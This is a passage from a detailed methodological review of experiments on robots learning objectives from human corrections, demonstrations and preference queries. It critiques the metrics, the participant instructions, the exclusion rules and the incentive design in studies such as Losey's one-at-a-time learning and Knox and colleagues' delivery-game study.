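The one-at-a-time robot did better overall on the final dot product (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but its advantage depended on the task (interaction F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). It was clearly ahead when two features were wrong, but its lead was too small to be statistically significant when only one was. Most other measures of what the robot had learned also varied with the task.

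| Measure | One-at-a-time robot with one wrong feature (height) | One-at-a-time robot with two wrong features (height and angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Final dot product | No significant difference | Better |
| Regret of the learned path | No improvement | Better |
| Height of the learned path | Worse | Better |
| Angle of the cup on the learned path | Better | Better |
| Wrong-direction updates | Fewer | Fewer |

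The dot product's sensitivity to scale probably does not explain the result with two wrong features. For any given push, the all-at-once robot changes the same weight as the one-at-a-time robot by the same amount, but it also changes the others. Extra changes in the right direction would raise its dot product, yet it scored lower, which suggests that many of them went in the wrong direction. The one-at-a-time robot's learned path also had lower regret, and regret depends on the path that the robot would plan, not on the size of its weights.

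When only one feature was wrong, participants just had to teach the robot to carry the cup lower, and the one-at-a-time robot learned the height less accurately than the all-at-once robot (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues call this surprising, but the update rule suggests a reason. If a push lowers the cup by 0.2 but tips it by 0.3, the one-at-a-time robot learns about the angle and discards the information about height. If the push lowers the cup by more than it tips it, the robot learns about height exactly as the all-at-once robot does. It can therefore never learn more about height from the same push, but it often avoids a mistake about the angle, and the results show both effects.

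The dot product hides this failure because it adds the features together. If the assigned weight on a feature is zero, errors on that feature do not change the dot product. In the simulation with the clumsy person, the assigned weights were 0.5 for lowness and 0 for distance from her body. A robot that wrongly learned a weight of 0.3 on distance would have made the mistake that one-at-a-time learning was supposed to prevent, yet it would have had the same dot product as a robot that left the weight at zero. The height and angle scores are less convenient to report than a single number, but they show which part of the learning went wrong.

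The one-at-a-time robot's most impressive result is that it made fewer wrong-direction updates (F(1,81) = 44.91 for the angle and 22.02 for height, both p < 0.0001). Some of this advantage comes from making fewer updates per push. If pushes were completely random and every update had an even chance of going the wrong way, a robot that updates two weights per push would average one wrong update per push, and a robot that updates one weight would average half as many, though neither would have learned anything. Fewer mistakes still help the person who has to correct them, but the count leaves out useful updates that the robot skipped. The share of updates that went the wrong way would have been a fairer comparison. The distance that the weights travelled has a similar bias, because changing one weight is a shorter step than changing that weight and another.

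None of this made a clear difference to what the arm did during the lesson. Losey and colleagues found no significant main effect on the regret of the executed path, and no significant effects on force or contact time. However, a main effect averages over both tasks, so an advantage on one can cancel a disadvantage on the other. They did find a significant interaction for executed regret, so the lack of a main effect does not mean there was no difference on either task.

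Executed regret can also miss real differences in learning. Like the task cost in the coffee-cup study, it includes any time the participant was holding the arm. If she corrects the robot halfway through and it learns perfectly, the executed path still includes the bad first half. The regret of the learned path avoids both problems because it scores the complete path the robot would plan with its final weights. If participants had been rescuing the all-at-once robot from its mistakes, they would probably have pushed harder or for longer. The experiment did not detect this, though with twelve people it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

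The 2018 abstract, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), concluded that people teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". The 2021 article argues more cautiously that one-at-a-time learning becomes more useful as the lesson becomes more complex, and that its value for simple lessons is not yet clear. The later claim fits the results better, although comparing one wrong feature with two is weak evidence for a claim about complexity in general.

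### Telling participants how the robot learns

Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating its understanding correctly (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031). They also reported less need to undo what it had learned (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). But they knew which robot they were using and how it learned. One statement they rated was that the robot had wrongly updated its understanding of aspects of the task they did not want to change. Someone who has just heard that the robot updates everything after each push can agree with that statement based on the description alone.

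It was sensible for the researchers to explain the difference, because participants would otherwise have spent part of the experiment working out how each robot learned, and their scores would have reflected that time as well as the quality of the learning rule. But the explanation makes the ratings much harder to interpret, and the pattern of answers adds to the doubt. Ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly on the statement "I successfully taught the robot how to do the task" or on how easy it was to undo a mistake. They did differ on what the robot had updated and whether it had needed re-teaching, which are closer to what the researchers had explained.

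Participants who said they had less to undo may still have been right, since the robot's own records contain fewer wrong-direction updates under one-at-a-time learning. But the ratings can't confirm this independently. An experimenter could have avoided this problem by calling the robots "red" and "blue", letting participants practise with each until they were comfortable, and explaining the difference only after the questionnaire.

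The explanation may have affected the pushes too. A person who knows the robot learns one thing at a time has a reason to straighten the cup first and then lower it, while with the all-at-once robot she might try to do both together. The objective scores therefore compare the two learning rules as used by people who know about them. That is reasonable for a product that comes with instructions, but the scores are weaker evidence about someone who doesn't know how the robot learns.

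According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier work on learning from corrections also assumed that people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. Participants who had just watched the desired path were unusually well prepared to make that prediction.

### Choosing a score to fit the claim

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To claim that the robot recovered the assigned weights, the researcher must fix the scale of the weights and then compare them. Regret of the learned path is better suited to showing that the robot could repeat the task unaided. To show that the person got a good result during the lesson, the researcher needs both the regret of the executed path and the effort it took. To show that the robot can apply the objective elsewhere, the researcher needs to measure regret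 in new scenes. Single-feature differences and wrong-direction updates are most useful for finding out why one of these scores is poor.

In *I Know What You Meant*, one of two later studies from Losey's group, ten people used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the researchers had made hard to demonstrate. In one task, they had to carry a cup of coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup, so a robot that copied them would learn to spill. The new method tried to infer what each person would have done with better controls by comparing their demonstration only with similar or simpler motions that they might have managed.

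This is a good use of an assigned objective, because comparing the robot with the demonstrations would have rewarded the robot for copying their mistakes. The researchers reported both the distance between the true and estimated weights and the regret of the learned path, and their method did better on both. Together, these results are more persuasive than either alone, because a difference in the scale of the weights could distort the distance but would not by itself produce a better path. The paper describes the tasks in words, such as dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but does not explain how the researchers presented them to participants. If participants heard only the goals, part of the measured distance may come from the instructions.

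In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot learned its reward with a set of neural networks. A network's internal weights do not correspond to features like height or tilt, so the researchers could not calculate a meaningful distance and scored the final path by regret. Fifteen people took part, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Each person taught the same task to robots running four different algorithms. The paper does not describe how participants learned the ideal motion, apart from the goal positions, which they marked themselves.

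Using regret, the researchers could compare very different kinds of robot, including one that used behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrated actions without learning a reward. The new method had significantly lower regret than behaviour cloning on the task of keeping away from the user, but the paper reports no significant advantage on the other two tasks. With five people per task, the lack of a significant advantage is weak evidence that the methods were equally good.

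## How well people infer an objective from demonstrations

Many different weights share the same best path, so whether participants who watch that path infer the intended weights depends on how people learn from examples. Several experiments have tested this by reversing the usual roles, so that the robot has an objective and the person has to work it out. These experiments were mostly meant to make robots easier to predict, but they also measure the step from θ\* to θp, which assigned-objective studies rely on.

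### Choosing scenes that reveal a car's priorities

Huang, Held and colleagues taught people the driving style of a simulated car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017; journal version in *Autonomous Robots*, 2019). The car's objective had five features, including how close it came to another car and how sharply it accelerated. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike. If another car is in the lane they need to join, the cautious one may brake and merge behind it while the aggressive one speeds up and merges in front. The researchers always showed the car behaving optimally, so they only had to choose which of 21,216 traffic scenes to show.

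Their program chose scenes by modelling the viewer. It assumed that she knows the features but not the weights, and that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each example:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The program added one scene at a time, always the one that most increased the probability that the modelled viewer assigned to the car's true weights. It stopped after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene would increase that probability.

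The choice of scenes depends on P(ξ | θ), which describes how well the viewer thinks a path ξ fits a candidate set of weights θ. A viewer who reasons exactly rejects every set of weights for which the path is not the best possible. One scene was enough to teach such a viewer, because every other set of weights would have produced an at least slightly different path. Real people can't see very small differences. Suppose the car merges nine metres behind another car. One rival set of weights would have put it ten metres behind, and a second would have put it in front. An exact viewer rules out both, but a person probably rules out only the second.

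Huang and colleagues therefore tried five models of a less precise viewer. In the most successful one, the viewer rejects a candidate only if its ideal path is, on average, farther than a set threshold from the path she saw. With a threshold of two metres, she would still consider the first rival possible, so the program would look for another scene to rule it out.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and showed each one program's examples. They excluded 30 who could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been. In each of six new test scenes, participants saw four paths, chose the one they thought best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating if they were right and the negative of that rating if they were wrong.

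In a follow-up, another group saw eight randomly chosen scenes, as if they had watched the car drive around. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets and used the one with median informativeness, so that an unusually good or bad draw would not skew the result. Two more groups saw examples that covered every strategy the car could use, such as merging in front and merging behind.

| Examples shown | Compared with | Difference in score |
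|---|---|---|
| Selected for the best approximate viewer | Selected for an exact viewer | Better, p = 0.025 |
| Selected for the best approximate viewer | Random scenes | Not significant, p = 0.23 |
| Selected for the best approximate viewer, plus full coverage | Random scenes | Better, p = 0.049 |
| Random scenes with full coverage | Random scenes | Not significant, p = 0.159 |

This is modest evidence that selecting examples helps. Huang and colleagues picked the best of the five approximate models after seeing the scores, which makes a low p-value in the first row more likely. The third row's result barely reaches significance, and they acknowledge that they did not correct it for multiple comparisons. They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.18. The figures would match if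 1.82 were a t value.

The score is also hard to interpret because it combines accuracy with confidence. Someone who gets four of the six scenes right averages 2 points if she always reports a confidence of 6, but only 1 point if she always reports 3. A set of examples could therefore raise the scores of people who are mostly right just by making them more confident.

The researchers added coverage because participants who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on scenes where it merged behind than participants who had seen neither kind of merge. The number of examples shown had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

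The coffee-cup study showed participants one desired path for each task. If people generalise from a robot arm's behaviour as they do from a car's, a participant who sees the arm carry a cup low may conclude that it should always carry cups low, however long the detour.

### The alternatives a viewer has in mind

A delivery robot takes two extra steps to go round a patch of mud. A viewer can conclude that the robot's penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as its penalty for two steps, but only because she can imagine it going straight through. If she mistook the mud for a wall, she would learn nothing about the mud penalty from the same detour.

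After the first demonstration, the observer knows only that crossing the mud costs more than two steps. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that she may now expect the robot to avoid mud even when that takes four extra steps. If it goes through the mud instead, she learns that the cost is at most four steps. The true cost in their example is three. This second demonstration corrects her expectation, but it would look unremarkable to someone who had never thought that the robot might take the detour.

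Earlier methods for choosing demonstrations compared the robot's path with alternatives made by changing one of its moves and assuming that it behaved optimally from there. Some of these alternatives avoid mud at first and go through it later, which no objective in the delivery task would produce, so a person is unlikely to think of them. Lee and colleagues instead sampled weights that the viewer might still believe, worked out the path that each would lead her to expect, and chose the demonstration that ruled out the most remaining weights.

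*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) was an earlier step in this work. Machine teaching means choosing a small set of examples that leads a learner to a particular conclusion. In both studies, participants played three grid games in which abstract shapes stood for things like mud. The researchers told them which features earned or lost points, but not how many. After watching demonstrations, participants entered the path they thought was best in six new grids, two at each of three levels of difficulty. This test is harder to pass by guessing than one that offers a choice of four paths.

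| Difficulty of the new grid | Correct in the 2021 experiments | Correct in the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89% | 86% |
| Medium | 68% | 71% |
| High | 36% | 40% |

The 2021 figures combine two experiments with 162 participants. For the 2022 experiment, the researchers recruited 216 participants and removed four as outliers. In the 2021 experiments, a grid counted as difficult if few sets of weights would lead to the right answer. The 2022 measure of difficulty also took into account which weights a viewer was likely to believe were correct after seeing the demonstrations.

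Most people could predict what the robot would do when a rough idea of its priorities was enough, but not when the answer depended on the exact trade-off between them. A lack of information in the demonstrations doesn't explain these failures. In the 2022 study, all four sets of demonstrations would have narrowed the range of possible weights equally for an ideal learner, and participants could watch them again before the test.

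In the first of the 2021 experiments, 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations per game. Those who saw the demonstrations that would be most informative to an ideal learner gave the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw moderately informative ones and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. These differences were not significant. Participants rated the demonstrations that were most informative by this measure as the least informative, perhaps because they could not take in so much at once.

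In a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, choosing demonstrations based on what the viewer likely expected raised success on difficult grids from 37% to 44% (p = .048) but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = .002), with no significant difference overall. Participants also found that these demonstrations took more effort. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

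A simpler change, showing consecutive scenes that looked alike and had little irrelevant clutter, worked better. In such scenes, a new patch of mud might be the only visible reason for the robot to change its route. In the second experiment from 2021, which had 108 participants, people who saw these demonstrations solved 45% of the difficult grids, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered and dissimilar scenes (p < .001).

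Participants did not always infer an objective. One described "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage" and matching movements to them. Two coders sorted 47 comments from the 2021 experiments. Depending on the coder, 25 or 27 comments described reasoning about rewards, 7 or 9 described imitation, and the rest were unclear. The comments were optional, so these counts can't show how common each approach was. The tutorials had also explained that paths earn points for particular features, which may have encouraged participants to think about rewards. Participants in a robot study who see only the ideal path have less reason to think that way.

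### Questions and explanations

People also draw conclusions about an objective from the questions a robot asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. If its preference query shows a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't, the person may think the robot is unsure about the location as well as the height.

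The researchers modelled a viewer who assumes the robot is unsure about the features that differ between the two paths. They then chose questions that would lead this viewer to infer correctly what the robot was unsure about. In an online study with 50 participants, people watched three such questions and then correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about.

In a later experiment, ten people taught a real arm to sort cups while the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this gap when the robot chose questions that also revealed what it had learned, but when it chose questions only to gain information, they were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. On a dish-stacking task, they let the more revealing robot work alone after about six questions, but kept answering the other robot's questions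 until the limit of twelve. According to the paper, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. That figure comes from regret relative to each person's true preferences, and the paper does not explain how the researchers knew them.

These participants judged what the robot was confident about, which is easier than estimating weights. But the result matters for studies that assign participants an objective, because a participant who is unsure what the experimenter wants may look for clues in the questions. If every option stacks the dishes, she may conclude that stacking is required and only height is undecided. Her understanding of the objective could then depend on which algorithm chooses the questions.

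An experimenter could avoid some of this guesswork by telling people the reward function's weights. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) distinguish explanations that describe features and weights from explanations that show behaviour. They expected descriptions to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones, where people may struggle to turn a list of numbers into a plan. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compares a broad range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity.

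Some evidence supports combining explanations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's behaviour better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019), 124 people tried to understand a program that played a strategy game. Some saw a map of the parts of the game that most influenced its choices, some saw bars showing its predicted rewards, and some saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than a control group.

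Sanneman and Shah also propose four ways to measure whether an explanation has worked. The experimenter can ask people to describe the robot's priorities in their own words, select the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several paths, or produce the best path themselves. Their score for the first method records only which of two features matters more. Someone who thinks mud is as bad as two steps would therefore get the same score as someone who thinks it is as bad as ten. With the right scenes, the experimenter can tell these two people apart by the paths they choose or produce.

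### Asking participants to predict before they teach

When a study assigns an objective, its demonstrations should rule out the other objectives a participant might plausibly have in mind. In the mug example, with the weight on length fixed at −1, seeing the arm choose path B over path A shows only that the weight on carrying the mug low is above about 0.29, although the assigned weight is 2. If the arm also takes a path that is 0.6 longer to travel 0.5 lower, the weight must be at least 1.2. If it does not take a path that is 0.8 longer to travel 0.3 lower, the weight can be at most about 2.67. Participants need this last demonstration to learn when a detour is too long, but it is easy to leave out because the arm appears to do the wrong thing.

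The experimenter can then show participants a new scene, without the robot's path, and ask them to predict the preferred behaviour before they teach. Because the scene is new, participants cannot answer by repeating a path they memorised from the demonstrations. Drawing a path for a seven-jointed arm would be difficult, so asking participants to choose from four animated paths, as in the driving study, would be more practical.

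How much a correct answer shows depends on the scene. Suppose the delivery robot's true penalty for crossing a patch of mud is 3 steps, but one participant thinks it is 2.5 and another thinks it is 3.5. The robot can cross several patches or go round all of them.

| New scene | Correct answer (mud costs 3) | Participant who thinks 2.5 | Participant who thinks 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches, or 4 extra steps | Go round (6 > 4) | Go round (5 > 4) | Go round (7 > 4) |
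| Three patches, or 8 extra steps | Go round (9 > 8) | Cross (7.5 < 8) | Go round (10.5 > 8) |
| Three patches, or 10 extra steps | Cross (9 < 10) | Cross (7.5 < 10) | Go round (10.5 > 10) |

Both participants pass the first test. Only the one who underestimates the cost fails the second, and only the one who overestimates it fails the third. Someone who reasons from weights and passes both harder tests must believe that a patch costs between about 2.67 and 3.33 steps. An experimenter who plans to compare weights therefore needs test scenes just on either side of the point where the right answer changes. If the study is only about getting a cup to travel lower, an easy scene may be enough.

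Even a well-chosen test can only rule out some values of θp, and it cannot show that a participant will act on θp when she teaches. She may pass by luck, or by using a rule of thumb, such as "go round unless it's very far", that happens to work in the test scenes. These scenes need to differ from the demonstrations in more than appearance. In the second 2021 experiment, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better specifically on difficult grids, and Lee and colleagues suspected that some of them were copying similar examples. The objective must also stay the same throughout the test. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants predicted what a robot would do in 12 simulated warehouse scenes from its statements about its plan, but its goal changed at random each time, so they could have predicted every plan correctly without learning a lasting objective.

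A participant who knows the weights may still give a wrong answer by making a mistake in planning the route. Lee and colleagues note that people could often solve the study's difficult grids only by calculating rewards exactly. To check for planning mistakes, the experimenter could tell some participants the numerical weights and give them the same test. If they also fail, planning is at least part of the problem, and the test will underestimate how well the demonstrations conveyed the objective.

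Tests can also be used to teach. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested people between demonstrations and used their answers to decide what to show next. This reduced the regret of their test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes the same kind of loop, in which people who predict the wrong path see the best one next to their own. They may then just remember the answer, so experimenters who want to report how well people understood the objective should reserve a few scenes for a final test.

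## Teaching the objective as money and testing understanding: the delivery-game study

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) told participants how much each feature matters, rather than having them infer it from demonstrations. They stated every weight as a sum of money, let participants practise, and tested whether they had understood. They mainly wanted to know how a person who knows the objective uses it to choose between two behaviours, a step that the robot-arm studies took for granted.

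### The game

A delivery van moves one cell at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. The objective is the total of these amounts:

| Event | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the game | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which also ends the game | −50 |
| Moving onto white road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick | −2 |
| A coin in the cell | +1 on top of the road cost |
| A roadblock in the cell | −1 on top of the road cost |

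Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but a coin only cancels the cost of white road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out from most cells.

The researchers avoided words such as "reward" and told participants to maximise the van's financial outcome. Between instructions, participants drove the van on maps each designed to teach one or two points, and then drove it twice on the map from the main experiment. Each person then answered 40 to 50 preference queries. Each query showed two segments of three moves, and participants could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell".

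The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $5 for a session of about 20 minutes. After exclusions, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

### How people turn an objective into choices

Most earlier methods assume that a person compares two segments by their partial return, which is the total reward collected during each. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead. For a short segment in a game without chance events, regret is the amount of money that the driver threw away along the way:

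regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

V\* of a cell is the most money the van can still make from there. If all three moves were the best available, the money earned plus V\* of the cell where the van ends up equals V\* of the cell where it started, and the regret is zero.

Suppose the van is eight moves from the destination. The best route crosses one cell of brick, because going round it would take two extra moves. The last move earns $50 and the seven before it cost $8 in total, so V\* is $42. In one segment, the van takes the first three moves of this route, including the brick. In the other, it drives three cells in the opposite direction along white road and would have to come back the same way.

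| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 − 2 − 1 = −4 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| V\* at the end | 46 | 39 |
| Regret | 42 − (−4 + 46) = 0 | 42 − (−3 + 39) = 6 |

Driving away has the higher partial return, because brick costs a dollar more than road, but driving towards the destination has lower regret. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who chooses by partial return picks the segment towards the destination 27% of the time, while someone who chooses by regret picks it 99.8% of the time.

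The researchers could calculate V\* only because they knew the reward. If participants had followed their own preferences and a model had predicted their choices badly, no one could have told whether the model or the assumed reward was wrong.

The researchers compared the models by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual answer. They fitted the scale of the rewards separately for each model, which has the same effect as fitting β, and calculated the loss on answers not used in the fitting. The last column below converts each loss back into a typical probability.

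| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 50%) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Freely fitted weights on start, partial return and end | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, though neither predicts very well. This is partly because every model has a loss of at least 0.69 on an answer of "same", so even a perfect model's average loss would not be close to zero. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This helps tell the models apart, but it probably makes the difference larger than it would be on randomly chosen pairs.

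Pairs with the same difference in partial return give more direct evidence that partial return can't fully explain participants' preferences. Among these pairs, participants still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

The fitted weights in the last row of the table show where regret, too, falls short. Pure regret would give weights of −1 on the value of the start, 1 on partial return and 1 on the value of the end. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Participants gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half the weight that regret requires to where it started. Of two faultless segments, a person with these weights tends to prefer the one that began in a better position, although the driver did nothing to earn that advantage.

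The lessons may partly explain these results. Participants had just driven the van through several complete games after being told to maximise its profit, which is good preparation for thinking about where three moves will lead. Knox and colleagues are confident that training and the interface can influence people's answers, and later experiments tested this directly.

### Scoring the learned objective against the assigned one

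The researchers then treated the assigned reward as unknown and inferred a reward from the participants' answers, once with the partial-return model and once with the regret model. For each learned reward, they computed the best policy, a rule that gives the van's move in every cell. They scored the policy by the money it would make under the assigned reward, averaged over all starting cells. A score of 0 matches random driving, 1 is the best possible, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Like the regret of the learned path in the one-at-a-time study, this score depends only on what the van would do without help.

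To see how much data each model needed, the researchers divided the 1,812 preferences into groups and learned a separate reward from each group. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference was significant at every group size except the smallest (p = 0.076).

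This comparison favors partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences purely to improve its results. With only the 1,437 preferences from the first batch, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. Partial return predicts choices from the difference between two segments' total rewards. If the segments have the same number of moves, adding $2 to the reward for every move leaves that difference unchanged. But white road would then earn the van $1 per cell instead of costing $1, and the best policy would be to drive around forever without delivering anything. The second batch removed this ambiguity by including segments that ended early.

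Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same prices, a kind of test the coffee-cup study lacked. Regret did better than partial return at some group sizes and about the same at others. The differences were clearest with about 90 and about 360 preferences, where partial return missed the near-optimal standard roughly twice as often.

The advantage of regret depends on people answering at least roughly as the regret model assumes. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong model in simulations, assuming regret for someone who chose by partial return worked worse than assuming partial return for someone who chose by regret. The human results also pool answers from different people. This is reasonable when everyone has the same assigned objective, but the study does not show that either method could learn what one particular person wants.

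### Removing 93 of the 143 participants

After the queries, participants took a seven-question comprehension check. The researchers removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a cut-off they chose from a histogram of the scores to try to keep standards high without losing too much data. They then removed 35 of the remaining 85 people, who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. They interpreted this choice as poor understanding or inattentiveness.

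The check covered the goal and what happens when the van meets a house, a sheep, a roadblock or brick. It also covered whether driving onto brick or into a roadblock is ever a good choice, which catches people who have mistaken a cost for a prohibition. But none of the questions covered amounts, so someone who thought brick cost $5 could get full marks. A prediction test with well-chosen routes would have caught that mistake.

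A participant could even pass while believing that the van is rewarded for collecting sheep. That was one of the possible answers, and someone who chose it but got everything else right would have scored 6. This is a good argument for the second exclusion rule. Another is that preferring a segment that ends in hitting a sheep is a large mistake. Three moves without a collision cost at most $9, so the segment with the sheep is always at least $41 worse than one without a collision. No reasonable reading of the instructions makes it the better choice, and a person who chose it may well have answered other queries carelessly.

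Even so, 41% of the people who had passed the comprehension check broke the sheep rule, which is surprisingly high for such an obvious error. A single slip was enough to exclude someone, even if she understood the game well. If 20 of her queries offered a choice between hitting a sheep and missing it, and she pressed the wrong key 2% of the time, she would have a 33% chance of exclusion. Some participants may also have understood the penalty but hit a sheep because they thought it was funny. The researchers could have checked how the 35 had answered the comprehension question about sheep, since anyone who correctly said that hitting one carries a penalty had not misunderstood that part of the objective.

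The exclusions affect the results as well as the sample size. Knox and colleagues tried adding to each model a fixed chance that a person answers at random, and were surprised that this did not improve the predictions. Part of the reason may be that they had already removed everyone who made the most conspicuous kind of random error. They also dropped every answer of "can't tell". If the 50 remaining people answered at least 40 queries each, they gave at least 2,000 answers, so at least 188 are missing from the final 1,812. The missing answers were presumably for the comparisons people found hardest.

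A rule like this would be much more dangerous if the disputed trade-off were subtle. For example, an experimenter might remove anyone who prefers a detour of two extra moves to crossing one cell of brick, when the detour costs only $1 more. A participant may know the difference and still prefer the detour because she thinks a bumpy road is bad for the parcels. The experimenter would record her as confused, although she understood the assigned objective and disagreed with it. Removing such participants would leave only people who agree with the answer key, so the robot's score would rise without any improvement in how it learns.

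Such a rule would also remove people who fully accept the prices. Under the regret model with β = 1, a person chooses the detour 27% of the time because the difference is small. Over five such queries, she has a 79% chance of choosing it at least once. It would be safer to exclude people only for their answers to separate comprehension questions, and to report the results with and without the excluded people. Knox and colleagues' experiments use only the filtered data, so their losses do not show whether the regret model also better predicts the answers of the other 93 people.

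### Knowing the prices and wanting the money

A participant who passes a comprehension check may still not care about the van's profits. Paying people according to the objective, as in the market experiments mentioned earlier, gives them a reason to care. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this induced value theory.

It works even though the experimenter doesn't know how much a participant likes money, as Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, shows. If R(q) is what the experimenter pays a buyer for q units, p is the price of each unit and U is her unknown utility for money, she chooses q to maximise U(R(q) − pq). Setting the derivative to zero gives

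U′ · [R′(q) − p] = 0

As long as she always prefers more money to less, U′ is positive, so R′(q) = p. She buys until the next unit would earn her no more than it costs, whatever the shape of U. If the experimenter pays $10 for her first unit, $7 for the second and $4 for the third, and the price is $6, she buys two.

Smith expanded the theory in 1982. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, list the five conditions from that version, and the delivery game can be compared with each.

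| Condition | What it requires | The delivery game |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | Participants always want more of the reward | True of real dollars, but uncertain for the van's dollars |
| Saliency | Participants' actions determine their pay, and they understand how | Not met |
| Dominance | The reward outweighs effort, boredom and other motives | Not met, since careful answers earned nothing extra |
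| Privacy | Participants see only their own payoffs | Hardly relevant with flat pay |
| Parallelism | The findings also hold outside the laboratory | Not tested |

Saliency is the condition that matters most here. According to the paper's appendix, everyone received the same $5, so a participant who cost the van $50 in every answer earned as much as one who always made the best choice. Healy gives a show-up fee as an example of pay that is not salient, and the $5 was in effect a show-up fee. Knox and colleagues describe a common design in which researchers teach participants a performance measure, give them an incentive to pursue it, or do both. Their own study relied on teaching.

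The results still have some value despite the flat pay. Smith accepted that people who enjoy a game can care about make-believe profits, and that this motivates them in the same direction as real money if they prefer higher scores. But he thought the results of such role-playing were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. The participants in the delivery study had approval ratings of at least 99% from earlier jobs on Mechanical Turk, so they were probably more willing than most people to do as a researcher asked.

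Participants' own preferences could still have produced some of the results. Even without instructions, most people would want a delivery van to reach its destination and not run over sheep. Someone who ignored the dollar amounts would therefore get many of the answers right, and a general liking for progress towards the destination would make her choices look more like regret than partial return. The assigned objective differs from common sense mainly in the small prices it sets for brick, roadblocks and coins. The researchers could have tested how much the instructions affected the answers by giving a second group different prices, such as brick that costs less than road, and checking whether that group's answers followed the new prices.

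Paying participants for their answers would have caused a different problem. Paying them the money that the van earned during the chosen segment would have given them a reason to choose by partial return. Adding the most that the van could earn afterwards would have rewarded them for counting the end of the segment and ignoring the start. Either scheme would have determined how people chose, which was the question under study. A bonus for good driving in the practice games would have avoided this. So would a bonus based on the profits of a van trained on the participant's answers, but that is much harder to explain.

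In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critique of the conventions of experimental economics, Gneezy warns that complicated payment schemes can confuse people and produce worse results than simpler methods with no incentive. He adds that small payments can undermine participants' existing motivation. He also argues that induced values can misrepresent people's behaviour when an experiment aims to measure preferences. That objection matters less for the delivery study, which needed participants to share a known objective so that the researchers could examine how they chose. It matters much more for a study of whether a robot can discover what people already want, because payment gives them a different goal.

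## Changing how people answer while the assigned objective stays fixed

Knox and colleagues looked for the formula that best describes how people choose between two short drives. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), four of whom worked on the earlier study, instead tried to get people to choose the way a given formula assumes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes learning a reward from preference queries.) They taught everyone the prices in the delivery game, then varied what people saw, how they practised, or only the question on the screen.

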